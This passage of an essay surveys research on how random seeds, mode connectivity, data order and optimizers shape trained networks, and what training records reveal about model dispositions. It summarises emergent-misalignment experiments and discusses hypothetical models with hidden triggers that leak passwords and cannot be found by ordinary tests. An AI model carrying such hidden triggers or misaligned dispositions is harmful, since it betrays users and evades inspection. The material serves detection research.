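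The formula includes neither the seed nor the data order. It describes an ideal statistical procedure, and the researchers note that gradient descent does not necessarily find the solutions this procedure favours. Even if it did, separate runs could end differently. At around 117,000 examples, about half of the runs would end in each solution. A forecaster could use the formula to find these odds without following training step by step, but not to predict which solution a given run would reach.

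These odds apply to ordinary training runs, and a developer who intervenes may get a different result. A commenter under Hebbar and Hubinger's post described a small network that learns to draw a boundary between two groups of points. Training it for about 100 steps with a penalty on large weights, and then without the penalty, produced a different boundary from ordinary training, and the new boundary lasted for at least 5,000 further steps. The commenter argued that an outcome random seeds would produce once in 10¹⁵ runs takes only about 50 bits of selection, which a simple intervention can supply. Another commenter agreed that this was probably possible but would not call it path dependence, because the path makes no difference in ordinary runs. Someone reading such a network's training record could ignore the random seed but would need to take the penalty into account.

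### How much a recipe can predict

Seeds are the easiest part of path dependence to measure, because a researcher can repeat a recipe and change nothing else. If B is a numerical score for some behaviour, its variance across many models splits into two parts:

Var(B) = Var(E[B | recipe]) + E[Var(B | recipe)].

The term Var(E[B | recipe]) is the variance between recipes, which measures how far apart their average scores are. The term E[Var(B | recipe)] is the variance within recipes, which measures how much runs of the same recipe differ. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between recipes. It is 1 if every run of a recipe gets the same score, and 0 if all recipes have the same average.

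Models trained with the same recipe vary, which limits how well anyone can predict a model from its recipe alone, however good their theory of training. Knowing the random seed removes this limit only for someone who repeats the run, since nobody can tell from the seed itself how it will affect the model.

Researchers have long known that the random seed affects the outcome of training. Hubinger cites experiments with BERT, an early language model, in which copies fine-tuned on the same data sometimes handled new tasks equally well and sometimes very differently. Researchers call this problem underspecification, meaning that many solutions fit the training data and the data do not determine which one a run will reach. More recent experiments show that the seed's effect depends heavily on the behaviour and the training recipe.

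The random seed mattered little in an experiment from *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on four versions of a dataset, with five seeds each. Three versions aimed to strengthen, weaken or reverse a preference for one grammatical construction, and the fourth was a control. The average shifts in preference were +0.73, −0.43, −0.29 and +0.03, respectively, while runs on the same version typically differed by less than 0.1. The intraclass correlation of these scores is 0.99, partly because the researchers designed the datasets to have opposite effects. Four similar datasets would have given a lower figure with the same seeds.

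Some of the variation between seeds in that experiment was consistent across datasets. The seed that produced the largest shift with one of the three active datasets also produced the largest with the other two, and the next two seeds kept their rank as well. A forecaster could therefore have used a seed's result on one dataset to improve a forecast for another. This is a rare case where the seed in a training record would be useful without repeating the run.

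Grammar generally seems fairly stable across seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) reports tests of 3,264 combinations of grammatical pattern and training configuration, each with three seeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seeds was 0.02, but it exceeded 0.16 in a tenth of the combinations.

A training recipe can predict one property of the resulting model well and another poorly. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. Three runs of one recipe, identical except for the seed, scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a Greek reasoning test. This 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they had spent several weeks building new datasets in response to smaller differences. They calculated that they would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe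 to reliably detect even their largest difference between recipes. In all three runs, however, the typical chain of reasoning was entirely in Greek.

Small effects can still be detectable if results are consistent across seeds. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to write short, plain answers, then gave it socially loaded questions that it did not have enough information to answer. Across three seeds, the training raised the share of these questions that the model answered anyway by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Training on longer, unedited answers to the same prompts lowered it by 1.53 points, and the ranges for the two sets of seeds did not overlap. But when the training data was short answers that kept their expressions of doubt, results varied widely across three seeds. So even a well-measured seed effect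 for one training recipe may not predict the seed effect for another.

Han's account also shows that a record can include a seed and still be incomplete. The seed fixed the order of the data in the style runs, but the program drew the starting values of the newly added weights separately, without a seed, so nobody can repeat those runs exactly.

### Agreement between seeds during training

The effect of the seed also changes over the course of a run. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models from the Pythia family, which researchers built for studying training. The models had between 14 million and 410 million weights, and each size came in five versions with different seeds. At a series of checkpoints, the researchers gave the models the same text and compared the probabilities p and q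 that two versions assigned to each possible next token s. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)),

which is zero if the two versions agree exactly. If p gives two tokens 50% each and q gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51.

Until about step 16, all the models gave every token nearly the same probability, and the divergence between versions hardly changed. The divergence fell sharply between steps 16 and 256, as the models learned how common each token is but still made little use of context. Between steps 256 and 2,000, when they began to use context, the versions moved rapidly apart. After that they slowly became more alike again. This happened faster in the larger models, and versions of the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started.

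The loss fell throughout, so the versions got better at predicting text even as they diverged. Two students who know only which answer is most common on a multiple-choice exam will both choose it for every question. After a week of study both will do better, but if they have read different chapters, their answers will differ.

The finished models agreed best on common tokens and on function words such as "the". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they were further apart on rare tokens than they had been before training. Fehlauer and colleagues saw the same late pattern of divergence and slow reconvergence in BERT models. They caution that the learning rate was still rising during the early phases, which may have affected the timing.

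If the random seed keeps mattering less as models grow, it should make little difference to how today's large models continue an ordinary sentence. That is a long extrapolation, because the largest model compared had less than a thousandth as many weights as DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model. A dangerous disposition may also resemble rare tokens more than common ones, because little training data may bear on it.

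### Emergent misalignment with different seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein come closest to a seed study of a dangerous disposition. They fine-tuned one version of each of 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another, for comparison, on secure code. Each version then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another AI model scored every completion for alignment from 0 to 10. The score for emergent misalignment is the secure-code version's average minus the insecure-code version's average. The table shows the 11 models with results from two seeds.

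| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Significant misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 | +4.42 | both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 | +1.21 | both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 | +2.06 | one seed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 | +2.29 | one seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 | +1.00 | one seed |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 | −0.37 | neither |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.22 | +0.18 | neither |
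| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | +0.29 | +0.24 | neither |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | −0.28 | +0.28 | neither |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.11 | +0.35 | neither |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.46 | −0.48 | neither |

Emergent misalignment scores vary much less between seeds than between base models, even though only two cases out of 12 were consistent. The scores have an intraclass correlation of 0.84, and their standard deviation is about 1.3 points overall but only about 0.5 between runs of the same base model. Without DeepSeek-V3.1, the correlation falls to 0.72. Both correlations are rough estimates because there are so few models. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.95 for all 11 models, and from about 0.25 to 0.9 without DeepSeek-V3.1.

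The count of two depends partly on the cut-off for statistical significance. One seed of Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed it (p = 0.051, against a limit of 0.05). DeepSeek-V3.1-Base missed it with a score of +1.34, higher than either of the scores that qualified Qwen3-235B, because its measurements were noisier. Judging by the published p-values, each DeepSeek score had a standard error of around one point, so testing the same model twice could easily have produced a gap as large as the one between its seeds. The best evidence of a real seed effect comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose scores were much more precise and had opposite signs. But this was the most striking of 11 comparisons, and a gap like it might appear among that many by chance.

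Even when the correlation between seeds is high, buyers may not need the training record. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models tended to show more misalignment (r = 0.67 across 13 models, including GPT-4o), and only models with more than 200 billion weights showed it with both seeds. Part of the variance between base models may therefore reflect model size, which anyone who has the weights can measure, but the trend depends on a handful of very large models and could have other causes.

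The choice of fine-tuning data mattered a lot. When the researchers replaced the insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models became significantly misaligned. This is less surprising than the result for code, because some of the test sentences were about human safety and harm. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on the insecure code but cut the learning rate to 3% of its default, the misalignment score fell from 2.38 to 0.56. A training record that omitted the learning rate would not have accounted for most of the difference between those two models.

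Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints from the middle of fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment at step 8 of 40 with either seed, although it had already learned at least 93% of the coding task. Both runs ended with the highest misalignment scores in the table. For this model, another run with a different seed would have predicted the outcome much better than an early checkpoint of the same run. Early checks would have been falsely reassuring, as Hebbar and Hubinger feared could happen when important structure forms late in training.

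### Path dependence and the value of a record

Even if training is very sensitive to its seed, the seed can affect the model's answers only through the weights. I(B;H|W) therefore remains zero, meaning that the training history adds no information about the answers once the weights are known.

Greater path dependence also does not make a record more useful to someone who can do only a limited inspection. Suppose half of all runs of a recipe produce a model that answers every question in French and the other half produce one that answers in English, depending only on the seed. A buyer can find out which model they have by asking one question, and then no longer needs the record. Now suppose every run of another recipe, whatever the seed, produces a model that gives away passwords when it reads a certain rare phrase. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss the phrase, but if a researcher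 finds it in one of these models, everyone whose records show the same recipe will know what to test for.

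## Mode connectivity: when two runs count as the same solution

When a researcher finds a phrase that makes one model give away passwords, warning the owner of another model is useful only if the two training runs ended in the same solution, at least in how the models handle passwords. One way to check is to blend the two sets of weights and test whether the blended models still work. Comparing the weights one by one would not settle the question, because two networks can have very different weights and give identical answers.

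Let θA and θB be the weights of two networks of the same design. For any λ between 0 and 1, the blend (1 − λ)θA + λθB gives each weight a value between its values in the two networks. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves along a straight line from the first network to the second. The loss barrier is

max over λ of { L((1 − λ)θA + λθB) − [(1 − λ)L(θA) + λL(θB)] }.

The term in square brackets is the loss the blend would have if loss changed evenly along the line. If the two networks have losses of 0.3 and 0.5 and the halfway blend has a loss of 1.4, the barrier is at least 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0. Some researchers subtract the average of the two networks' losses instead, which makes little difference when those losses are close. Two networks with similar losses and almost no barrier between them have linear mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a set of weights with low loss.

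### Curved and straight paths

If the straight line has a high barrier, a curve may still avoid it. One way to build a curve is to add a third set of weights, θC, and bend the path towards it:

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θA + 2t(1 − t)θC + t²θB.

The path starts at θA and ends at θB, and gradient descent can adjust θC until the loss is low along the whole path. In 2018 two groups found low-loss curves between image classifiers trained from different random starting weights. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) points out that one well-known early pair, trained on the large ImageNet collection of photographs, was less independent because both models came from the same pretrained network.

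A low-loss curve joining two networks is weak evidence that they are alike. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) note in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that earlier theorems imply such a curve exists between any two networks that fit the same data, provided the networks have enough spare weights. Very small networks may have no such curve between them. Suppose a network outputs w₂w₁x and should output x. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both perfect, but every continuous path between them takes w₁ through zero, where the output is zero. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* that in a simple class of networks with l layers, the perfect solutions form 2^(l−1) separate pieces.

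### Swapped neurons

A straight line can also fail for a trivial reason. Take a network with two neurons:

f(x) = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x).

In network A, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so the first neuron responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones. In network B the neurons have swapped places, with w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1. Both networks compute the absolute value of x. In the halfway blend, both weights are zero, and so is every output. With squared-error loss on the data points x = 1 and x = −1, A and B have a loss of 0 and the blend has a loss of 1. The barrier between A and B is therefore 1, even though their outputs are identical. If we swap B's neurons back, the barrier disappears.

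This is why researchers align networks before comparing them, by searching for a reordering of one network's neurons that matches the other's. They can't try every ordering, since a layer of 512 neurons has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶. Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that all the solutions ordinary training finds are linearly connected after the right reordering. The evidence for this is best in very wide networks. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) still found large barriers after aligning image classifiers of standard or double width.

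Rescaling weights, like reordering neurons, can leave a network's function unchanged. If a neuron outputs a·max(0, wx), multiplying w by 100 and dividing a by 100 does not change its output. But halfway between (w, a) = (1, 1) and (100, 0.01), the neuron outputs about 25.5x for positive x instead of x, and a larger scaling factor would increase the error. Zhao and colleagues also derive cases in which the barrier has no upper limit.

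### When data order stops mattering

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used barriers to find out how long a training run remains sensitive to chance. Their procedure, called instability analysis, has four steps:

1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two copies and train both to the end, with the same settings but different data orders and different random alterations of the images.
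3. Measure the barrier between the two finished networks.
4. Repeat with other values of k, and find the point after which the barrier vanishes.

The researchers measured the share of images that a network misclassified, rather than the loss, at 30 points along each line. They called a network stable if the worst blend's error was less than 2 percentage points above the endpoints' average.

| Network | Images | Stable from |
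|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | The start |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When the copies separated at the very start, for every network except LeNet, their blends were no better than guessing. Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which alone could explain why they stay connected. To test this, Frankle and colleagues gave late copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run of their own, and the results were practically the same.

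For these networks, a record of the data order in the last four-fifths of training would not help identify which connected region a run ended in, but it might help locate the network within that region. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the experiment and finds that when copies separate late, the loss along the line is flat but its curvature still varies. The analysis does not cover changes to the recipe, such as replacing AdamW with the newer optimizer Muon, which may lead to a different region.

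### Text classifiers with different reading strategies

Earlier work on images had suggested that networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model end up linearly connected. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found that text classifiers often do not. The study compared copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds, which set the data order and the starting values of a small final layer.

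In one task, the classifier had to decide whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A classifier that only checks for shared words would accept both. This shortcut works well on ordinary test sentences, so the researchers also used a diagnostic set of sentence pairs on which it fails.

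The classifiers that were misled by shared words were well connected to one another, and so were those that were not, but there were barriers between the two groups. The researchers measured these barriers only on ordinary sentences. The loss of the blended models on those sentences thus helped to predict how the original classifiers would answer the trick sentences.

Juneja and colleagues clustered the classifiers by convexity gap, the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models. This is a stricter measure than the barrier between the endpoints alone. Suppose the loss along the line goes 1.0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.2, 1.0. The barrier is zero because the loss never rises above the endpoints, but the convexity gap is 0.5 because the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.7 partway along. Classifiers in the larger of the two resulting clusters were sensitive to grammatical structure, while those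 in the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words. In a second task, recognising duplicate questions, cluster membership predicted how well a classifier handled rearranged words.

These clusters also resemble the stable "yes" and "no" models that Hebbar and Hubinger imagined. As fine-tuning on the duplicate questions continued, some word-matching classifiers near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, but those near the middle of their own cluster became more firmly part of it. Juneja and colleagues suggest that connections early in fine-tuning may therefore predict a classifier's final strategy.

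However, the clusters also differed in their scores on ordinary sentences, so a good enough ordinary test might have detected part of the difference without measuring any barriers.

### Networks that rely on a planted shortcut

Lubana and colleagues created the difference in strategy themselves. They trained one network on photographs from ten categories, each marked with a small box whose position revealed the category, and another on unmarked photographs. The first network learned to use the box's position, while the second had to recognise the objects. The researchers then tested both on counterfactual images, the same photographs with the box in a random place. The first network's accuracy fell sharply, while the second's did not change.

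A simple low-loss curve joined these two networks, but the straight line between them had a barrier, even after the researchers reordered the neurons. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must rely on different features of the input if no straight low-loss path connects them, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordering. They do not claim the reverse, and networks that rely on different features might still be linearly connected, especially if the features are about equally complex.

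Their fine-tuning experiments show why this matters for removing an unwanted behavior. They took networks that had learned to use the box and fine-tuned them on 2,500 unmarked photographs. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and kept relying on the box. They also tried a method that deliberately creates a barrier between the new network and the old one and trains the new one to process marked and unmarked images alike. The table gives accuracies for networks first trained on data in which 60% of the images had a box.

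| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning, small learning rate | Fine-tuning that creates a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in the right place | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Box in the right place, unrelated photograph | 90.1% | 8.8% |

A buyer who tested only unmarked photographs would slightly prefer the first network, which follows the box even when the photograph shows something else. The lack of a barrier between that network and its predecessor would have been a useful warning. Both parts of the new method contributed to the improvement, so the barrier alone does not explain it.

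### Transformers and generative models

Most of this early work concerned image classifiers of older designs. Language models are transformers, which have more symmetries. In a transformer's attention layers, several units called heads decide how much each token should draw on the others. Each head does this by multiplying a matrix of "query" weights by a matrix of "key" weights. If M is any invertible matrix, then

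(W_Q M)(W_K M^(−T))ᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ,

so M can change both sets of weights without changing what the head does. One can also reorder the heads, or rotate the running vector that the layers pass along, as long as every layer's weights rotate to match.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, searched for reorderings and rotations that minimized the blends' loss. For small image transformers trained separately on the same photographs, this reduced the barrier from 1.69 to zero. For two small language models in the style of GPT-2, the barrier fell from 4.35 to 0.41, but only to 1.58 when the researchers allowed reordering without rotation. The search needs data to measure the loss, but not a training record.

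Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, used more of the symmetries and transformed both networks instead of one. They applied the method to independently trained pairs of Pythia models:

| Model size | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| 410 million | 4.99 | 0.37 |
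| 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |

A barrier of 0.23 means that the worst blend typically gives the correct next token about a fifth less probability than the original models. Barriers also stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights, but were markedly higher for OLMo-7B, a model of similar size. Li and Shen suspect that differences in data, starting weights or the course of training explain the gap.

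In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) retrained all the attention and feed-forward layers of transformers from new starting weights. They found linear connections only on small datasets, not on ImageNet or large collections of text. They also showed that rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order, removes many of the symmetries. For a head of size 64, it reduces the number of free entries in the matrix M from 4,096 to 64.

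The two results may not conflict. Tran and colleagues aligned networks by making their weights similar, without looking at the loss of the blends. When Li and Shen tried a method of that kind on the billion-weight Pythia models, the barrier was 4.75, slightly worse than with no alignment. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a failed alignment does not prove two networks are disconnected, because nobody has a complete list of a deep network's symmetries or a way to certify that an alignment is the best possible. In Li and Shen's work, for example, transforming both networks instead of one reduced the barrier for a medium-sized image transformer from 1.05 to 0.82. The two approaches are mathematically equivalent, so the barrier fell only because the search found a better alignment.

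A measured barrier is therefore only an upper limit on the barrier that would remain under the best alignment. This makes Lubana and colleagues' conjecture hard to apply to large, separately trained models, because it draws its conclusion from the absence of a connection, which researchers cannot establish. The problem is probably smaller for models fine-tuned from the same base model, because their neurons tend to stay in the same positions.

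Researchers have also found connections in other kinds of model. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports straight paths between models that divide their work among specialised sub-networks, once the models' components are reordered. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) built curved paths between separately trained image generators by moving a few layers at a time and retraining after each move. Building one path took 59 hours on a single graphics card. Training loss along the paths stayed about as low as at the ends, but the networks there generally produced worse images, so low loss does not guarantee equally good behaviour even on the task a network was trained for.

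### From connection to disposition

Two linearly connected networks can behave very differently on inputs outside the dataset used to measure the barrier. Suppose a network outputs x + cz, where z is 1 if the input contains a rare phrase and 0 otherwise. One copy has c = 0 and another has c = 100. On data without the phrase, every network on the line between them outputs x, so the barrier is zero. When the phrase appears, the two copies' outputs differ by 100. A model that leaks passwords could be connected to a harmless one in the same way.

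Whether two runs count as connected can depend on the dataset, even without a rare phrase. Frankle and colleagues found that copies of Inception-v3 that separated late enough in training were connected on test images, but none of the copies met the same standard on training images.

Connected networks can also differ on familiar inputs. When Kiss and colleagues moved a very wide image classifier a tenth of the way towards an aligned partner, its accuracy rose by an average of 0.18 percentage points, while an equally long step in a random direction had no such effect. This suggests that the partner had learned something the first network lacked. The difference may be easier to see between a language model that answers directly and one that first writes out its reasoning. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues that every model on the straight line between such a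 pair works.

Still, agreement on one dataset often extends further than the example with the rare phrase suggests. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) looked for ways to change a layer's weights without affecting a small network's outputs on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. In the hidden layers, between 94% and 99% of these directions of change still had no effect, to first order, when they added 10,000 new digits. At least 96% still had no effect when they added photographs of house numbers. In preliminary experiments, networks that shared their early training also shared many of these directions. So for most inputs, a connection may be better evidence than its definition guarantees. But one direction that the test data don't reveal is enough for a hidden trigger, and the experiments did not look for triggers.

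An inspector who knows the suspicious phrase can simply give it to the model and see what happens, instead of measuring the barrier on inputs that contain it.

### Reference models

Measuring a barrier requires two sets of weights and some data, but no training record. Instability analysis also requires a checkpoint from step k and the means to repeat the rest of the training.

Suppose researchers publish one BERT classifier from each of Juneja and colleagues' clusters. The owner of a third classifier, fine-tuned from the same BERT model for the same task, could measure its barrier to each and predict how it will handle the trick sentences, without knowing its data order or seed. The classifier's weights determine its cluster, but the cluster is hard to read from them without other weights for comparison. For a fine-tuned model, the base model is often the most convenient reference.

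The comparison can only transfer knowledge that someone already has about the reference model. If nobody has discovered that a published model leaks passwords, the owner of a model connected to it has no reason for alarm. If someone has, a low barrier is a reason to try the same phrase on the owner's model, but a high barrier doesn't justify skipping the test. An owner who cannot obtain the leaking model's weights cannot measure the barrier and may have to compare training records instead.

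## Effects of data order and optimizer

Two training records can list the same data but differ in its order or in the optimizer, and anyone comparing them has to decide whether the difference matters. A developer who puts all the material of one kind first changes the order much more than a new seed does, since a new seed only reshuffles the data.

### Learning two tasks in opposite orders

A network that trains on one task and then another usually forgets much of the first, so two networks that finish on different tasks will behave differently. To remove this effect, Mutlu gave pairs of small image classifiers the same final training in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026). Both networks in a pair started from identical weights. One learned to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4 (task A) and then 5 to 9 (task B), while the other learned B before A. Both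 then trained on all ten digits (task C), with the same batches in the same order and the optimizer's memory cleared beforehand.

Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks classified at least 97% of test images correctly and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 steps of task C. The matched networks still gave different answers for 3.06% of images on average. After all 10,000 steps, the networks in all 20 pairs each misclassified about 1.5% of images, and the two networks in a pair disagreed on 2.7%. Two networks with 1.5% error each can disagree on at most about 3% of images, so the paired networks seem to have made mostly different mistakes.

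Mutlu compared the networks' internal activity using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which gives the same result however the neurons are ordered. Let X be a table of one layer's activity, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same table for the other network. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. CKA is 0 if no neuron in one layer correlates with any neuron in the other. It is 1 if both layers treat the same images as similar and the same images as different, to the same relative degree. If each layer had only one neuron, CKA would be the square of the correlation between the two.

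Mutlu's history score is one minus the average CKA of two layers:

H = 1 − (CKA₁ + CKA₂)/2.

The matched pairs scored 0.139 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.127 to 0.153. For single neurons, this would mean a correlation of about 0.93, so the two networks in a pair represented the digits similarly but not identically. The difference did not fade with more training. In a separate experiment with five pairs, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 steps of task C and 0.190 after 50,000, by which point the networks' accuracies differed by an average of only 0.18 points. Five pairs are too few to show that the difference grows, and Mutlu does not claim that it does.

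The effect also appeared when both tasks had the same labels. In another five pairs, task A was to read upright digits and task B was to read digits rotated by 90 degrees. All five pairs matched in accuracy, and their average history score was 0.162.

One possible cause is that the networks' neurons output zero and receive no gradient when their input is negative, which can make old structure hard to change. Mutlu replaced them with neurons that pass on 1% of a negative input. After 50,000 steps, the score was 0.115 with these neurons and 0.155 with the usual ones at the same learning rate. The score was lower in all five pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

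The remaining difference had little effect on how well the networks could distinguish digits. Mutlu froze each network and trained a new final layer on its internal activity. With 50 labelled examples per digit, the networks that had learned A first were 0.6 points more accurate, but with 500 examples the gap was 0.1 points.

Mutlu reports no comparison with pairs that learned the tasks in the same order but with different shuffling, so it is unclear how much of the 0.139 comes from reversing the tasks rather than from any small disturbance. CKA is also symmetric, so the score cannot be used to tell which network learned A first. The networks are small and were trained on MNIST, an easy set of digit images. The experiment shows that task order can have a lasting effect on features and errors, but it cannot show an effect on goals because a digit classifier has nothing resembling one.

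### Data order and later fine-tuning

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model follows rules, which is closer to a disposition that developers care about. They trained small transformers on an invented language of short personal profiles, with details such as a person's name, job and pet. Five rules restricted how these details could be combined. For example, anyone named Alice had to be a builder. They call a sentence "aligned" if it satisfies every rule that applies to it and "misaligned" if it breaks one, and they intend no wider meaning.

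On average, 40% of the sentences in pretraining were misaligned. This share stayed constant for 20 models and rose from 5% to 80% for another 20. All the models then had the same fine-tuning, which contained no misaligned sentences.

When the fine-tuned models wrote sentences freely, both groups almost never broke a rule. The researchers then used prompts that triggered a rule and stopped just before the word it governed, such as a profile of Alice that ended with "works as a". The models that had seen a constant share of misaligned sentences gave rule-breaking completions a significantly higher probability than the other group did. Because the researchers had kept these prompts out of the training data, the prompts tested whether a model could apply the rules to new cases, whereas the freely written sentences may have been partly memorised.

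In another group of models, the share of misaligned sentences fell from 80% to 5%. Just before fine-tuning, these models did better on the prompts than those whose share had risen, as expected, since they had recently seen mostly aligned sentences. After the same fine-tuning, they did worse, breaking the rules about as often as models that had seen 80% misaligned sentences throughout. The models whose share had risen did about as well as those that had seen 5% throughout.

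A buyer who tested the rising-share and falling-share models with these prompts before fine-tuning would therefore have chosen the wrong one. A list of the training sentences would not have helped, because both models had trained on the same sentences. The buyer would have needed to know the order of the sentences and, from earlier experiments, what effect that order has.

Looking inside the models might also have helped. To complete a sentence about Alice correctly, a model has to draw on the earlier word "Alice". The rising-share models did this mainly in their first layer, and more strongly than the constant-share models even during pretraining. When the researchers blocked this connection after fine-tuning, the rising-share models broke the rules much more often.

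Rule-following here is a disposition rather than a goal, because the models only fill in words and have no other way to bring anything about.

In their other experiment, Bruijns and colleagues trained transformers to copy either the first or the last token of a string, depending on four examples in the prompt. When training used equal numbers of both tasks throughout, only 22 of 100 models learned to do this for new strings. When the mix began at 90% copy-last and moved gradually to 50%, all 100 did. The researchers then fine-tuned the successful models to refuse one of the tasks. Models trained on the equal mix temporarily began refusing the other task too, but those trained on the changing mix mostly did not.

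The reason seems to be that the changing mix produced more separate circuits. Replacing the output of the second attention layer with its average reduced the accuracy of models from the equal mix to 52% for copying the first token and 43% for copying the last. In models from the changing mix, accuracy fell to 2% for the first token but stayed at 99% for the last.

This second experiment does not isolate data order, though, because the changing mix contained about 70% copy-last examples overall. In all five runs, a constant mix of 85% and 15% also produced models that handled new strings. An uneven mix may work because it leads a model to learn one task before the other, even when the data are in no particular order.

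Evidence from larger language models is more limited. Han trained the Korean model on style and safety in both orders. When safety training came last, the model declined to answer 97.0% of the questions for which it lacked information, compared with 91.8% in the other order. Han ran each order only once, so does not attribute the difference to order. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) reports an average score of 86.25% when training for harmlessness came before training for helpfulness and 82.09% in the reverse order, and treats these as comparable. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) presents evidence that a model learned information contained only in the order of its training examples. A record that listed those examples without their order would omit that information.

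### How optimizers choose among perfect solutions

An optimizer's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some of the solutions that fit the training data rather than others. Recent work often compares Adam, the basis of AdamW, with Muon, a newer optimizer that the developers of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 have used. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight, while Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its inputs in different directions. Muon changes each update so that all its nonzero singular values are about 1, which makes the step about the same size in every direction the update affects.

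Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, prove where simplified versions of the two optimizers end up when a linear network has a single training example. Take a network with two weights that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and should output 1 for the input (3, 4). With the loss ½(3w₁ + 4w₂ − 1)², the gradient is

(3w₁ + 4w₂ − 1) × (3, 4).

Both weights start at zero, where the gradient is (−3, −4). The Adam-type optimizer uses only the sign of each entry, so it raises both weights by the same amount at every step until they fit the example at (1/7, 1/7). The Muon-type optimizer divides the gradient by its length, so it raises the weights in the ratio 3 to 4 until they reach (3/25, 4/25).

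| | Adam-type | Muon-type |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | (1/7, 1/7) | (3/25, 4/25) |
| Output for (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| Output for (4, −3) | 1/7 | 0 |
| Larger of the two weights | 0.143 | 0.160 |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.202 | 0.200 |

Both networks fit the training example perfectly but give different outputs for (4, −3). Of the solutions that fit the example, the Adam-type optimizer has found the one whose largest weight is smallest, and the Muon-type optimizer has found the one whose largest singular value is smallest. For a single row of weights, the largest singular value is the row's length.

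The theorems require squared-error loss, weights that start at zero, and step sizes that shrink towards zero but have an infinite sum. They cover a sign-based stand-in for Adam and a version of Muon without momentum that computes singular values exactly. With one training example, the gradient has only one direction, so this version of Muon follows it and finds the same solution as plain gradient descent. The example therefore shows how Adam's bias differs, but not what is distinctive about Muon.

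The starting weights matter as well. If they are (4/25, −3/25), the Muon-type optimizer adds the same correction as before and ends at (7/25, 1/25). The network still outputs 1 for (3, 4), but it also outputs 1 for (4, −3). This optimizer never changes the network's initial response to (4, −3) because the two inputs are perpendicular.

A tester who had tried only (3, 4) could not tell these networks apart, but could predict the untested output exactly from a record of the optimizer and the starting weights.

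### Learning the strongest pattern first

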